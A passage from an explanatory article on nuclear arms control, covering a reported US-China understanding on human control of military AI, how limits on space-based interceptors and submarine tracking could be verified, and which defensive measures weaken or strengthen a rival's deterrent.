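Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The three-way declaration does not mention AI, and neither country has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding appears broader than that of November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

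Such a promise could reduce the danger of an automated launch, but an outsider could not check whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The promise also would not restrict research, so either country could keep looking for the other's submarines.

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting doubted that AI could be overseen by an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, because private companies do most AI research. The federation suggests smaller steps, such as regular talks and a system for reporting incidents. Generous and colleagues want states to agree on whether AI data centres are legitimate targets, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in a crisis.

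### What could inspectors check?

States have verified limits on missile defence before. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few fixed sites, and each side checked the other mainly by satellite. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

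Orbiting interceptors would be easy to count but perhaps hard to tell from other satellites. Inspectors could still find hidden ones because a defence needs so many. By the American Physical Society's figures, stopping even one solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 missile takes about 1,600 interceptors. If a state hid that many among 10,000 communications satellites, inspectors who examined 20 at random before launch would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This assumes that they could recognise an interceptor and that companies would let foreigners inspect their satellites. Politics is a bigger obstacle than verification, because the United States is building Golden Dome and would have to give up part of it.

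Restraint on tracking submarines would be much harder to verify. If a state broke a promise not to follow missile submarines, its attack submarine would be hidden, so only the defender's sensors could reveal the violation. A ban on following with active sonar would be easier to check because the target can usually hear the pulses, but the defender might give away the target's position by complaining. Inspectors could watch for ships laying seabed cables, though the same cables might serve earthquake research. They could not verify limits on software that searches existing recordings.

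States could instead agree to keep attack submarines out of certain waters. Banning them from the approaches to submarine bases would help Britain and France most, since each usually has one boat on patrol. The area would also be small enough for them to police. Larger sanctuaries would suit Russia and China, which keep most of their boats in protected seas. The United States would give up the chance to follow those boats from the start of a patrol, so it would probably want something in return.

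### Whose security improves?

A state usually threatens a rival less by protecting its own weapons than by learning to defeat the rival's. The table assumes that each measure works as intended.

| Measure | Effect on the rival's deterrent |
|---|---|
| Replacing weak codes, adding separate communication links | None, and the rival has less reason to fear a launch made in panic |
| Decoys, netting and quieter submarines | None, though the rival loses some ability to limit damage in a war |
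| New means of retaliation | Little if they are poor first-strike weapons, more if they are fast and accurate |
| AI research into weaknesses | Depends on whether the state repairs its own or exploits the rival's |
| Keeping a broken code secret | Weakens it if the rival still uses the code |
| Large missile defences, or following missile submarines | Weakens it |
| Verified caps on warheads or interceptors | Strengthens it |

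Protective measures can worry a rival when combined with other capabilities. Quieter submarines are harmless by themselves, but a state that could also find its rival's submarines would be safer from retaliation and more able to attack. Replacing a weak code doesn't have this drawback, and a state can start without anyone's agreement. It can also publish the repair, since other nuclear powers are less likely to fire by mistake if the links to their forces are secure.
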